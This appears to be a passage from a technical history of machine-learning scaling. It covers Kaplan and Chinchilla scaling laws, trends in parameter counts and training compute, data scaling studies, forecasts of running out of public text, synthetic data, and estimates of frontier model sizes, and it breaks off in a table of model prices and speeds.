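Four months before the GPT-3 paper, Kaplan and colleagues, also mostly at OpenAI, had measured how a language model's loss depends on its scale. The loss here is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text, and fitted three formulas:

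L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the training compute in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each). The first two formulas apply when nothing else limits the model, and the third when developers divide the compute optimally. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5%, doubling the data by 6% and doubling the compute by 3%. At that rate, halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that such small exponents make it important to divide a compute budget well.

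Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra compute on size:

optimal N ∝ C^0.73, optimal D ∝ C^0.27

With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about five times larger and give it only about twice the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this seems to contradict the exponents, since doubling the data lowers the loss more than doubling the parameters. But L(D) describes a model that goes through a limited dataset repeatedly until its test loss stops falling. The advice on compute assumes plenty of fresh text, and depends on how long to train. For that case, the researchers fitted

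L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

where S is the number of training steps, adjusted for batch size (the amount of text processed per step). The second term shrinks much faster than the first, so long training soon stops paying. The best use of compute keeps the second term at about a tenth of the first. If the model becomes ten times larger, keeping that ratio takes only about 26% more steps. Most of the extra data goes into larger batches, which become efficient as the loss falls.

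A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. The model's ratio of width to depth matters even less than its exact size. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of a model with GPT-2's shape, which has 48 layers and a width of 1,600. The image networks of the 2010s were much more sensitive to depth.

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no theory for when their formulas would hold. The formulas also contradict each other if extended far enough, because the recommended amount of data grows too slowly to support the predicted loss. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute and a trillion parameters, but thought these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, and Brown and colleagues found at most a slight departure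 from the predicted trend.

OpenAI followed the advice only in part with GPT-3. For GPT-3's compute, the fitted formula gives a best size of at least 300 billion parameters, so the model was smaller than recommended and trained on more text. Still, OpenAI favoured parameters over training data more than earlier developers had. The 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 took about as much compute as RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters, but trained on 300 billion tokens instead of 2 trillion. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study concluded that parameters and data should grow about equally.

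### What surveys call a "large" language model

Surveys of language models disagree about how many parameters make a model "large", and sometimes contradict themselves. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) give three thresholds in *A Survey of Large Language Models*. The abstract has tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, the background section has "hundreds of billions (or more)", and in practice the survey covers models above 10 billion. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that no consensus exists. They cite LLaMA as an example of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but their table lists it at 65 billion.

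*Software Testing with Large Language Models* (2023) repeats the phrase about hundreds of billions of parameters and adds Codex to the examples, though Zhao and colleagues list Codex at 12 billion. Other papers, including *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025), set the threshold at one billion. *Model Compression and Efficient Inference for Large Language Models* (2024) also uses one billion, but it dates "large" models back to GPT-1 and BERT, Google's 2018 model, which are both below that threshold.

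GPT-2 therefore counts as large under the one-billion rule but not under the ten-billion rule. The choice of rule also affects how much growth a history records. The table by Zhao and colleagues starts with the 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 in October 2019, so it omits most of the increase since GPT-1.

### Trends in the number of parameters

Datasets that include models of every size are a better source for growth rates. Villalobos and colleagues included a model if it had more than 1,000 citations, was historically important, beat the best previous result on a relevant test or was put to important use. They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of model size over time. R² is the share of the variation that a line explains.

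| Period and group | Models | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1952 to 2018 | 109 | 39.1 months | 0.62 |
| 2018 to 2022, one trend | 129 | 4.2 months | 0.31 |
| 2018 to 2022, below 20 billion parameters | 102 | 8 months | 0.25 |
| 2018 to 2022, above 70 billion parameters | 27 | no trend | 0.00 |

Growth clearly accelerated, but these rates are rough. According to the abstract, language models grew by five orders of magnitude in four years. Doubling every 4.2 months would multiply their size by only about 2,800 in that time, or three and a half orders of magnitude. The larger figure apparently comes from comparing a typical 2018 model, with 30 million parameters, to the largest 2022 model, with 2 trillion.

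Villalobos and colleagues prefer to fit two separate trends after 2018, but warn that dividing so few models by both date and size risks overfitting. Sorting by size also distorts the slopes. A group that excludes every model above 20 billion parameters will show slower growth than the field as a whole, because it leaves out newer models that exceed the limit. The flat trend among the largest models depends partly on a few early mixture-of-experts models, and including them makes the largest language models seem to shrink over time.

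The measured doubling time also depends on the starting date. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier study of parameter counts from 2000 to 2021, which found doubling times of 18 to 24 months across all fields. The 39-month figure is an average over a period that starts in the 1950s, although 80% of the models in the dataset date from after 2010.

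Our World in Data's *Language-based AI systems have grown rapidly in recent years* also shows that notable systems shifted towards language from about 2017. A rising share of large language models would steepen the overall trend even if model size did not grow faster within any field. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the earlier study found that growth in language models alone sped up between 2016 and 2018, to a doubling time of 4 to 8 months.

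### The gap between 20 and 70 billion parameters

After 2020 the dataset contains many models below 20 billion parameters and a cluster above 70 billion, but none in between. To test whether chance could explain this, Villalobos and colleagues assumed a single exponential trend with random scatter. They simulated a set of 238 models 10,000 times and recorded the widest gap between two groups of at least ten. A gap as wide as the real one had a probability of about 1 in 100,000.

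Ten thousand simulations are too few to measure such a small probability directly, so the researchers must have extrapolated this figure. They also assumed one steady trend in the simulation, although they had just found that growth sped up in 2018. For the 71 language models alone, 12 of which were above the gap, the probability was 0.02, which is moderate evidence that the gap was real.

Part of the gap came from keeping only the largest model in each paper, which excluded a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM and a 39-billion-parameter version of the Korean HyperCLOVA. A 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic did not meet the criteria. The researchers still found it odd that hardly any paper had its largest model in this range.

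They considered several causes:

- *Special hardware.* Models above some size might need a supercomputer instead of rented machines. But most models on both sides of the gap ran on chips that cloud companies rent out.
- *Unequal resources.* Rich companies might build the large models and universities the small ones. This does not explain why the companies, which built small models too, avoided the middle.
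- *Splitting the training.* A single machine with 8 or 16 GPUs can train up to about 20 billion parameters. Going further means dividing the model between machines, and after paying that engineering cost, a developer may as well build something much larger. Developers who corresponded with the researchers did not describe this as a major factor.
- *Running the model.* One GPU can hold a finished model of 20 billion parameters but not one of 40 billion. The research collective EleutherAI gave this as its reason for stopping at 20 billion.
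- *Competition with GPT-3.* GPT-3 was so far ahead in size that anyone hoping to beat it had to build a model at least as large or find a new method. Others worked on different problems with small models.

Villalobos and colleagues thought competition was the best-supported explanation for the gap, because most models above it had set records in generating text and most of those below it had not. But they noted that an earlier jump of the same size, by the word-embedding model Word2Vec, had left no gap. They expected the gap to close within a few years, and it soon began to fill. Zhao and colleagues list two models within it, a translation model with 54.5 billion parameters from July 2022 and LLaMA, with 65 billion, from February 2023.

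### Trends in training compute

Sevilla and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 models chosen by similar criteria. They found that compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010, roughly in line with the improvement of computer chips, and about every six months afterwards. The table shows how the estimated doubling time depends on the period chosen.

| Period | Models | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
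|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1952 to 2009 | 19 | 21.3 | 16.2 to 31.3 |
| 2010 to 2022 | 98 | 5.6 | 5.0 to 6.2 |
| 2012 to 2022 | 91 | 5.7 | 4.9 to 6.7 |
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 | 2.8 to 6.2 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 | 3.3 to 7.1 |

Starting in 2012, with AlexNet, instead of 2010 makes almost no difference. Sevilla and colleagues preferred 2010 because researchers were already training competitive deep networks on GPUs by then.

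Splitting the later period in two has a much larger effect. Each half shows faster growth than the whole, which is possible because the first trend line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the second starts lower, at about 5 × 10¹⁹. A few enormous game-playing systems, such as AlphaGo Zero, came near the end of the first half and raised its trend line. An influential OpenAI analysis by Amodei and Hernandez had found a doubling time of 3.4 months from 15 models up to 2018. Lyzhov compared the record-holders of 2017 and 2020 and found a doubling time of more than two years, because GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Both estimates depended heavily on where AlphaGo Zero fell in the period they covered.

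Sevilla and colleagues resolved the conflict by treating "large-scale" models from late 2015 onwards as a separate trend, with a doubling time of about ten months. They first picked these models by eye and then set a numerical cut-off to match. Moving the cut-off changed the doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The estimate therefore depends little on the exact boundary, but this does not establish that there are two trends, and the researchers were not confident of the distinction.

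Their inclusion rules introduce other biases. Papers from 2020 onwards had little time to collect citations, so the researchers chose those by judgement. They also dropped five models with unusually little compute for their date but kept those with unusually much. Counting only models that set a new compute record gives a doubling time after 2016 of 8.5 months, or 7.5 without two versions of AlphaGo. Growth after 2010 was much faster than before under all these choices, but a figure such as "every six months" could easily be wrong by several months. Epoch AI has since extended the dataset, and *Computation used to train notable AI models* (Mathieu, Giattino and colleagues, 2023) marks which figures come from developers and which are Epoch AI's own estimates.

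### How much compute each gain in accuracy took

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) examined how much this computation had improved performance. They searched 1,058 papers for results on five tasks, including ImageNet, and related each model's error rate to its computation. On ImageNet, the computation for one pass through the network rose as about the ninth power of performance, where performance is one divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore took about 500 (2⁹) times as much computation. The 95% interval for the exponent is 7 to 13.9, which corresponds to about 130 to 15,000 times as much computation.

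Theory suggests that the cost need not rise so steeply. A typical statistical error falls at best in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so halving it takes four times the data. If the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the data, training costs 4 × 4 = 16 times as much, so the cost rises as the fourth power of the factor by which the error is reduced. Thompson and colleagues concluded that much more efficient methods might be possible.

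Computation explained 43% of the variation in ImageNet performance. Other causes account for the rest, such as the better training that raised ResNet-50's accuracy without adding computation per pass. The exponent also depends on the error measure. Between the smallest and largest EfficientNets, it is about 12 for top-1 error but below 6 for top-5 error.

For the other tasks, few papers reported the computation per pass, so Thompson and colleagues estimated training computation by multiplying the number of processors by their speed and the training time. The resulting exponent was 7.7 for question answering and about 50 for object detection, name recognition and translation. An exponent of 50 implies that halving the error would take about 10¹⁵ times as much computation. Progress on those three tasks cannot have come mainly from computation if it required increases that large, so the exponent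 is of little use for forecasting.

By the same method, ImageNet's exponent was about 14 instead of 9. In the paper's best-known projection, Thompson and colleagues estimated that cutting the ImageNet error from 11.5% to 5% would take 100,000 times more computation and cost about $100 billion. They did not expect anyone to pay such sums, and offered the projection to show how much more efficient methods would have to become. With an exponent of 9, the same improvement would take only about 1,800 times more computation.

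## How much data the larger models needed, 2017 to 2026

Many surveys, including Alom and colleagues' *The History Began from AlexNet*, print a chart in which deep learning keeps improving with more data, while older methods do better on small datasets but level off. That survey cites no measurements for its chart. From 2017, several groups measured how deep networks improve with data and found steady gains, but only if the networks grew along with the data.

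### Three hundred million pictures

Between 2012 and 2017, image networks grew and graphics cards became more powerful, but the usual training set was still ImageNet's million or so pictures. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of a much larger set. The researchers used JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 300 million images in 18,291 categories. Software had assigned the labels from web signals, and about 20% of them were wrong. The researchers trained a 101-layer ResNet on these images, then fine-tuned it on other tasks.

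Training on JFT-300M raised top-1 accuracy on ImageNet from 77.5% to 79.2%. That is a small gain for 250 times as many images, since better training methods alone later added 3.7 points to ResNet-152. Object detection, in which a network finds and names each object in a picture, improved more. The score on the COCO benchmark rose from 34.3 to 36.7 out of 100, and to 37.4 when the network was trained on ImageNet before JFT-300M.

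Sun and colleagues also trained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. The detection score rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images, so each tripling of the data added about the same number of points. The number of categories mattered little. With 30 million images, the score was 31.2 using only the categories that match ImageNet's and 31.9 using all 18,291.

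Larger networks gained more from the extra data. Replacing ImageNet with JFT-300M added about 1.9 points for a 50-layer ResNet and 3 points for a 152-layer one. An earlier study had found that detection stopped improving with 100 million Flickr photographs. Sun and colleagues attributed this to the study's "smaller" networks, AlexNet and VGG, and also suggested that the Flickr labels were noisier and the pictures less varied. VGG-16 is smaller than a 101-layer ResNet only in depth, and has about three times as many parameters.

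The JFT-300M figures probably understate the value of the data, because the score was still rising when training ended. That training made four passes through the dataset and took two months on 50 graphics cards. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that researchers who used Instagram pictures also found logarithmic gains, and that network capacity limited the benefit in all the work it surveyed.

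### Learning curves in four fields

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, ran a broader test at the Chinese company Baidu, which took about 50 years of GPU time. They split each training set into subsets, each about twice as large as the one before, and searched for the network size that did best on each subset. Over most of the range, the results followed a power law:

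error ≈ α × m^(−β)

Here m is the number of training examples, α is a constant and β sets how steeply the error falls. The last two columns of the table follow from β.

| Task | Measure | β | Fall when data double | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Image classification | top-5 error | 0.488 | 29% | 4 times |
| Image classification | top-1 error | 0.309 | 19% | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | character error | 0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
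| Translation | token error | 0.128 | 8% | 220 times |
| Predicting characters | loss | 0.0936 | 6% | 1,600 times |
| Predicting words | loss | 0.0656 | 4% | 39,000 times |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because a language model's loss is not an error rate and part of it can never disappear, since nobody can predict every next word. Still, the small exponents for language help to explain why language models later used so much more data than image networks.

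Better designs lowered the curves without making them steeper. Two quite different kinds of recurrent network had almost the same exponent when predicting words. In the character-prediction models, switching the optimiser shifted the whole curve by about 5%.

Networks of a fixed size eventually stopped benefiting from more data. A speech recogniser with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. The continually rising curve in the surveys therefore covers networks of increasing size. For ResNets on ImageNet, doubling the number of images required about 49% more parameters.

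The other half of the chart has less support. Hestness and colleagues found that ResNets did no better than guessing with fewer than about 25 images per class, which fits the claim that deep learning does poorly with little data. But neither they nor Sun and colleagues ran any older methods for comparison. Hestness and colleagues cite 2001 work by Banko and Brill on choosing between easily confused words, where older methods apparently kept improving as a power law on up to a billion words, so such methods do not always level off early.

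Hestness and colleagues were puzzled that Sun's group had reported a logarithmic gain instead of a power law. Four dataset sizes spanning a factor of 30 can hardly distinguish the two, because a power law with a small exponent looks almost straight on a logarithmic axis. When extrapolated, however, a logarithmic gain eventually carries a score past 100, whereas a power law approaches a limit. Hestness and colleagues expected the power law to end at an error floor set by mislabelled and ambiguous examples, but they had not reached that floor in any real application.

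### The vision transformer

The vision transformer largely lacks a convolutional network's built-in assumptions about neighbouring pixels and repeated patterns. It cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and treats them like the tokens of a sentence. Attention can connect any patch to any other from the first layer, so the network must learn their spatial relationships from data.

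Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, pre-trained vision transformers on three datasets and fine-tuned them on ImageNet. After pre-training on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the transformers performed worse than ResNets, and a version with 307 million parameters performed worse than one with 86 million. With 14 million images, the two versions performed about equally well. The larger versions showed their full benefit only after pre-training on JFT-300M.

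| Network | Pre-training images | ImageNet accuracy | Pre-training cost (TPU core-days) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Transformer, 307 million parameters | 14 million | 85.30% | 230 |
| Transformer, 307 million parameters | 303 million | 87.76% | 680 |
| Transformer, 632 million parameters | 303 million | 88.55% | 2,500 |
| Large ResNet (BiT-L) | 303 million | 87.54% | 9,900 |

The compute figures in the table also reflect differences in training settings. In a more controlled comparison, the transformers needed a quarter to half as much computation as ResNets to reach the same performance.

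Another experiment varied only the number of JFT images. When trained on 9 million images, a small vision transformer did much worse than a ResNet-50 that used similar compute, but it did better with 90 million or more. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", meaning that enough data can replace built-in assumptions.

The amount of data at which vision transformers overtook ResNets depended on the training method. The 2020 study used no extra regularisation for the smaller subsets, and within a year researchers had found much better ways to train these networks. In the 2021 comparison by Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet alone was about level with ResNet-50. Smith and colleagues later found that convolutional networks tied with vision transformers after pre-training on four billion pictures. The 2020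 result is good evidence that vision transformers need more data or stronger regularisation than ResNets, but not that they always perform better when data are plentiful.

### Getting by with fewer labels

Transfer learning reduces the number of labels each new task needs. A network first learns general visual features from a large dataset, then adapts to a task with few examples. On 19 tasks with 1,000 training examples each, the largest vision transformer averaged 77.6% accuracy after pre-training on JFT-300M. The 307-million-parameter version averaged 76.3% after the same pre-training and 72.7% after pre-training on 14 million images instead. People or software still had to label the pre-training images, so the total need for labels does not shrink in this case, but many tasks can use the same pre-trained network.

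Augmentation produces more training examples by altering images that are already labeled, as it did for AlexNet and DenseNet. But the altered copies contain no new objects or scenes, so they cannot fully replace new images.

Self-supervised pre-training hides part of each example and trains the network to predict it, so it needs no labelled data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried this with masked image patches, and their 86-million-parameter transformer reached 79.9% on ImageNet, two points more than without pre-training but four points less than after pre-training on labelled images. Self-supervision was already standard for language models, because the next token in any text serves as the label. Developers of these models were limited by how much text they could collect and afford to process.

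### Chinchilla

By early 2022 the largest dense language models had 137 to 530 billion parameters, but most had trained on about 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 had. This followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues to spend most extra compute on size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, re-examined that advice at DeepMind by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways:

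- *Fixed sizes.* They trained each model size for four different lengths of time, then found which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.50 and the best number of tokens as C^0.50.
- *Fixed compute.* For each of nine compute budgets, they trained models of many sizes. Small models had too little capacity and large ones saw too little text, so plotting loss against size gave a valley. The bottoms of the valleys gave exponents of 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens.
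- *A fitted formula.* They fitted one equation to all the final losses, which gave exponents of 0.46 and 0.54.

The equation in the third method is

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little training.

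All three of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had found exponents of 0.73 for parameters and 0.27 for tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which developers normally lower gradually until training ends. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run. The loss partway through such a run is higher than it would be if the run had been planned to end there, so they underestimated short training runs. Their models were also smaller, many with fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best model size did not follow an exact power law as compute grew.

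To test the result, DeepMind trained a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Both have 80 layers, but Chinchilla is half as wide, which cuts the parameters to a quarter. The MMLU scores in the table are for tests with five worked examples, and the LAMBADA scores are for tests with none.

| | Chinchilla | Gopher | GPT-3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 280 billion | 175 billion |
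| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 300 billion | 300 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6% | 60.0% | 43.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 77.4% | 74.5% | 76.2% |

Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and lost in four. DeepMind also changed the optimiser, the tokeniser and the mix of text, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Hoffmann and colleagues add that a model trained on more text is more likely to have seen test passages, and that they had only two comparable runs at this scale. Even so, the result showed that a model does not need hundreds of billions of parameters to match Gopher's performance.

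The "Chinchilla rule" of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from the Chinchilla paper's projections by its first method, which give 20.2 billion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and 21.2 trillion for one with a trillion. For a model of GPT-3's size, the paper recommends 4.2 trillion tokens in its text but 3.7 trillion in its table, or 24 and 21 tokens per parameter. Both figures are more than ten times what GPT-3 used.

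### The replication

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reported problems with the third method. Its published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with 20, which the other two methods supported. The confidence interval for one exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was also implausibly narrow, because an estimate that precise would have required about 600,000 training runs and DeepMind had done only a few hundred.

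DeepMind had not released its data, so Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the runs from a chart, reading each point's position and converting its colour into a loss. Their fit to these points was

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

The corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter and an exponent of 0.51 for parameters, with a standard error of 0.02. The Chinchilla team confirmed that the discrepancy arose because their fitting program averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them, which made the values so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. Rounding the exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published version added to the problem by inflating the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

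The replication corrected the formula and also strengthened the practical rule, because all three methods now give consistent results. The refitted values are better than the 2022 ones for calculating losses or budgets.

The best ratio is not fixed. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues, who found that better text calls for fewer tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that the rule minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget, so developers who want a model that is cheap to run often train a smaller one for longer.

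### GPT-3's budget spent differently

The training compute of GPT-3 was roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D = 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

If D = 20N, the same formula becomes C = 120 × N², and the best size for that budget is

N = √(3.15 × 10²³ / 120) ≈ 51 billion parameters

with about 1 trillion tokens. By the Chinchilla rule, OpenAI should have built a model less than a third as large and trained it on more than three times as much text.

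The refitted formula predicts a loss of 2.01 for GPT-3 as built and 1.99 for the smaller model, a difference of less than 1%. The formula describes DeepMind's text and tokeniser, so these figures don't forecast GPT-3's actual loss, but they show that loss changes little with model size near the optimum. A small difference in loss can still accompany a large difference in test scores. The same formula gives 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, which scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. The more certain benefit of the smaller model is that, with 51 billion parameters, it costs less than a third as much to run as GPT-3.

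### Repeating the same text

The Chinchilla rule sharply raised the demand for text. A 530-billion-parameter model from 2022 was trained on 270 billion tokens, but under the rule it would have needed about 11 trillion. Most languages have far less text than that, so some developers would have to reuse what they had. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that the Chinchilla formula does not distinguish new tokens from repeated ones.

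Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure what repetition is worth. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens. For longer repetition they fitted the formula

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*))

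U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the number of new tokens that would be equally useful. The constant R*, about 15, sets how fast repeated text loses its value.

| Passes through the data | Tokens processed | Worth in new tokens |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 × U | 1 × U |
| 4 | 4 × U | 3.7 × U |
| 16 | 16 × U | 10.5 × U |
| 40 | 40 × U | 14.9 × U |
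| no limit | no limit | 16 × U |

When data are limited, Muennighoff and colleagues recommend using extra compute to increase the number of passes over the data somewhat faster than the number of parameters. With 25 billion different tokens, a model chosen this way reached a lower loss than the one the Chinchilla formula suggested, with 27% fewer parameters. They also found that adding Python code to the training text could double the number of useful tokens, even for models tested only on ordinary language.

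One clear flaw in the formula is that it implies repeating data can become useless but never harmful. In the researchers' own experiments, loss rose partway through some long runs, including one with 44 passes over the data. They expected that suitable regularisation could prevent this.

The value of repetition also depends on the kind of training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that in fine-tuning on long worked solutions, several passes over a smaller set could beat one pass over a larger set for the same compute.

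### Forecasts of the text supply

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared the supply of text on the public web with the growth of training sets to estimate when that text might run out. In their first version, as Muennighoff and colleagues cite it, they expected high-quality English text to run out by 2024. Their June 2024 revision estimates that public human text as a whole will run out between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

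The revised estimate of supply starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, the index holds about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the researchers put the median at 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 to 2,100 trillion. They then assumed only 10% to 40% of the text is good enough to use and that repetition multiplies its value by three to five. This leaves an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

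"Running out" here means that a single training run would use the whole effective stock. Under the Chinchilla rule, such a run would need

C = 6 × D² / 20 = 6 × (4 × 10¹⁴)² / 20 ≈ 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

The projection of demand starts from the largest datasets of 2024, about 10 trillion tokens, and assumes they keep growing at the past rate of 2.4 times a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years. Epoch AI has also published a faster rate for language datasets, 3.7 times a year, which would bring the date forward to 2027. Training models on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends would also use up the supply sooner, by about a year at five times the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters.

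Compute figures from 2026 fit the median forecast fairly well. Epoch AI listed xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundredth of the compute at which the text would run out. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reported that training compute for leading language models was growing five times a year. At that pace a hundredfold increase takes just under three years, which again points to 2028. The calculation assumes that all the extra compute goes into training on text in the Chinchilla proportion, and larger undisclosed runs may exist.

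Published dataset sizes suggest slower growth. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion for a large model from Arcee. The leading companies often keep their dataset sizes secret, so this comparison cannot show how much text the largest models of 2026 used.

Villalobos and colleagues consider several other sources of text. Social media and messaging services hold about a quadrillion tokens each, but using them would postpone the shortage by only a year and a half, and training on private messages would gravely violate users' privacy. Paying people to write is too expensive, since ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. The researchers think it likely that synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient training will together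 overcome the shortage.

### Training with unlimited compute and little data

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked what a developer should do if compute were unlimited and only text were scarce. They cite estimates that each year web text grows by 3% while spending on pre-training compute quadruples. They limited their main experiments to 200 million tokens of text, a tiny amount by current standards.

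The usual methods soon stopped helping. Loss eventually rose with more passes, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The remedy was much stronger weight decay. The largest models needed a setting of 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. With this change, loss fell steadily with size:

L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. Theory for linear regression predicts the same thing: well-tuned regularisation removes the peak of double descent.

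By this formula, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 3.43, so Kim and colleagues trained several models separately and combined their predictions. Combining three 300-million-parameter models was enough to bring the loss below that limit. The estimated loss for an unlimited number of such models was 3.34, or 3.27 if each one trained for longer with less weight decay. Kim and colleagues suggest that separately trained models learn different features of the same text.

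Kim and colleagues got their best result by increasing both the size and the number of models. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match it. Running eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one, but they trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate the eight and kept 83% of the improvement.

If a fivefold saving held for the largest models, it would delay the shortage of text by about two years at the growth rate of 2.4 times a year. Whether it would hold is far from certain. The limit of 3.43 comes from fitting three constants to only four model sizes, and Arcee's 17 trillion tokens are 85,000 times the 200 million used in the main experiments. The researchers found that the savings persisted in tests with more tokens and predict that they will continue, but nobody has shown this at the scale of a leading model.

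### Synthetic text

Language models can also write training text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Models can therefore produce enough text, but those trained repeatedly on other models' output can lose the variety of human writing, and errors are hard to filter out when answers can't be checked automatically. Synthetic data had worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where programs can check the results.

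Rephrasing existing web pages is a more cautious approach, because the content still comes from people. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), researchers at Meta tested it by training more than 1,000 models. Models learned no faster from rephrased text alone than from ordinary web text. But when the data budget was large, models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster. Training on invented textbooks alone gave clearly worse results in many subject areas. Using a model with more than about 8 billion parameters to write the training text did not necessarily improve it, so the method needs fairly little computation.

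By 2026 developers were using synthetic text at very large scale. For Trinity Large, the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens, including about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web text, 1 trillion in other languages and 800 billion of code. If all the rephrased web text went into the 20-trillion-token training mixture, it made up about 32% of the total, close to the 30% that worked best in Meta's experiments. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* does not compare the model with one trained on human text alone, so it shows the method is practical at this scale but not how much it helped.

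## Smaller leading models, then very large sparse ones, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had about 1.8 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, according to the Epoch AI newsletter article *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024). At that rate of growth, the largest models would have had close to 10 trillion by the end of 2024. Erdil instead estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. The companies had published none of these figures, so the evidence that leading models had shrunk was indirect.

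### Estimating size from price and speed

To produce a token, a chip has to read from memory every parameter used for that token, so a smaller model generates text faster on the same hardware. A provider can also process many users' requests together and read the parameters once for all of them. This makes each token cheaper, but each user's text arrives more slowly. Estimating a model's size therefore requires knowing both its price and its speed.

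| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second for each user | Estimated parameters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | $60 | not stated | 1.8 trillion |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | at most 55 | not stated |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 | 400 billion |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | $10 | 100 to 150 | 200 billion |

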